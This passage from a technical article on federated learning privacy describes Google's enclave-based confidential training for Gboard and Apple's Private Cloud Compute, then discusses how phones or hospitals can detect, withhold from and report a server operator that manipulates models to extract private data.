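Google has since changed how it trains models for Gboard. In the older system, phones computed gradients, and an owner could in principle inspect the app to see whether it used secure aggregation. That took "substantial effort", and the owner had no way to verify what the server did. In the new system that Daly and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, phones upload encrypted training data, and the training takes place in enclaves on the server:

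1. The phone receives an encryption key and an access policy. The policy contains the full text of the training program and the hashes of the software that will run it.
2. The phone checks that a public log lists both the policy and the software of the service that manages the keys. That service also runs in enclaves.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to the software named in the policy. The operator receives only the results that the training program releases, such as a model with noise added.

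The phone no longer receives a model to train, so it cannot run the checks on weights, gradients and losses. Protection depends instead on the published program, which has to limit each person's influence on the model and add enough noise. Anyone can read that program in the log, even without owning a phone. The key service also prevents a restart attack like the one that Takagi and Hasegawa's auditors guard against. If training fails in round 206 and the program last released a model in round 200, it can resume from rounds 200 to 205. It cannot resume from an earlier round, because that would let the operator get a second result with different noise.

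The new system also has practical advantages. To train a Japanese language model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. For an English model, the new system reduced zCDP, a standard measure of privacy loss, from 0.641 to 0.215 while keeping typing performance about the same. Google has used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

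Google introduced the approach for statistics before using it for training. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, March 2025) announced a version for analysing data from phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, October 2025) reported that Google was using it to study how people use AI features on their phones.

The system makes the server much easier to verify, but not the software on the phone. That software checks the log and the attestation, and Eichner and colleagues note that it usually contains the list of hashes and keys it will accept. A dishonest client could skip these checks or send a second, unencrypted copy of the data somewhere else. Users still have to trust the app or rely on researchers who inspect it.

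An auditor also has to read the training programs carefully, because a program can add random noise and still fail to protect privacy. The 2026 paper includes a short sample program, meant only to illustrate the interface, that adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a running total. Suppose the total is 100 without a certain person's record and 101 with it. The program can release 111 only if the record was included, and in that case it would do so about one time in 21, revealing with certainty that the person took part.

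At present, the company that runs the system also approves the policies. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require an independent auditor's approval, but Google's production system didn't when they revised their paper in March 2025. The log lets outsiders find a bad policy, but phones can still accept it before anybody notices.

The enclaves are another weak point. The same paper's guarantees don't cover physical attacks, side channels (such as patterns in memory access) or flaws in the processor. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a newer design, for statistics rather than model training, that combines enclaves with cryptographic aggregation to reduce how much users have to trust any one party.

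### What Apple has documented

Apple has published less about its federated-learning client. Its job advertisement for a *Senior machine learning platform engineer, Evaluation & Privacy* mentions private federated learning systems "that run across millions of user devices". But according to Eichner and colleagues, who work for a competitor, Apple had not open-sourced its client or server code.

Apple's most detailed transparency measures concern Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's privacy page, users can export a report of the requests their device has sent. When Apple extended the service to Google's data centres in 2026, it set up a public-key-style chain of evidence for the new machines. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only record of all the Google hardware used, and attestation that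 relies on at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components.

These measures cover requests to finished models, not federated training, so they don't help anyone verify the training client on an iPhone. Apple also says that it doesn't use people's private data to train its foundation models, and that it uses differential privacy when collecting usage statistics from users who opt in. These commitments are useful, but users have to take them on trust unless someone can inspect the client software.

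### What to do after an alarm

Even a reliable detector helps little if the client responds badly. Carletti and colleagues suggest that clients notify the server when they detect a handcrafted attack, but this would warn a dishonest operator. Notifying an honest operator could help, but the client should send the message directly to the operator's security staff, because an intruder on the training server could delete it.

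The safest immediate response is to send nothing. A phone that does this hardly attracts attention, because it looks like one that somebody unplugged. In the older Gboard system, 15 million phones received training work for the Japanese model at least once, and 6.5 million of them (43%) never finished any. In a federation of five hospitals, however, a missing response will be obvious at once.

However, a refusal can reveal private information. Suppose the server uses Geminio to look for photographs of weapons. Clients that have such photographs see high losses and refuse to train, while the others continue. The server can then infer which clients probably have the photographs, although it hasn't received any. Refusals based only on the model's weights don't have this problem, because they don't depend on the client's data. A client that uses other checks could skip some honest rounds at random,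 which would make its refusals less informative but waste some training.

Reporting the attack to someone the server doesn't control is more useful in the long run. Hospitals can contact one another directly. Phones that train through a service in the operating system could report to the operating system's maker, which could then block the app from further training. If one company supplies everything, users would have to report to an independent researcher or a regulator, and they may never see an alarm unless the app shows it.

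An outside body could also collect reports from many phones. In the earlier example of 5,000 phones with a false positive rate of 1%, it should expect about 50 false alarms, give or take 7. If the server attacked 100 of the phones and they all detected it, the total would rise to about 149, which is clearly abnormal. An attack on a single phone would go unnoticed, because a total of about 51 is within the normal variation.

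A single victim therefore needs evidence that others can check, so the client should keep a copy of the suspicious model. Identical rows of weights are good evidence because anyone can see them in the file. A jump in the losses is harder to prove, since another person would need the client's private data to reproduce it. The client also has to show that the model came from the server. If the server signs every model it sends, its operator can't later deny sending one. Signing also prevents a client from framing the server with a fake model, which gives an honest operator a reason to do it.

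A server can also stop selecting cautious clients. It could send everyone a crudely manipulated model, see which clients refuse it, and then attack only those that accepted it. Suppose 2,000 out of 100,000 phones run a detector. The test round sets off 2,000 alarms, and later attacks set off none. Alarms that go only to the server don't hinder the attacker, but if they also go to an outside body, it learns of the manipulation before the later attacks begin.

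An excluded phone would probably not detect the exclusion, because phones can go without training work even when nobody is trying to exclude them. In the Japanese example, 20.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones never received any. A hospital would notice much sooner, because it normally takes part in every round and can ask the other hospitals whether training has continued without it.
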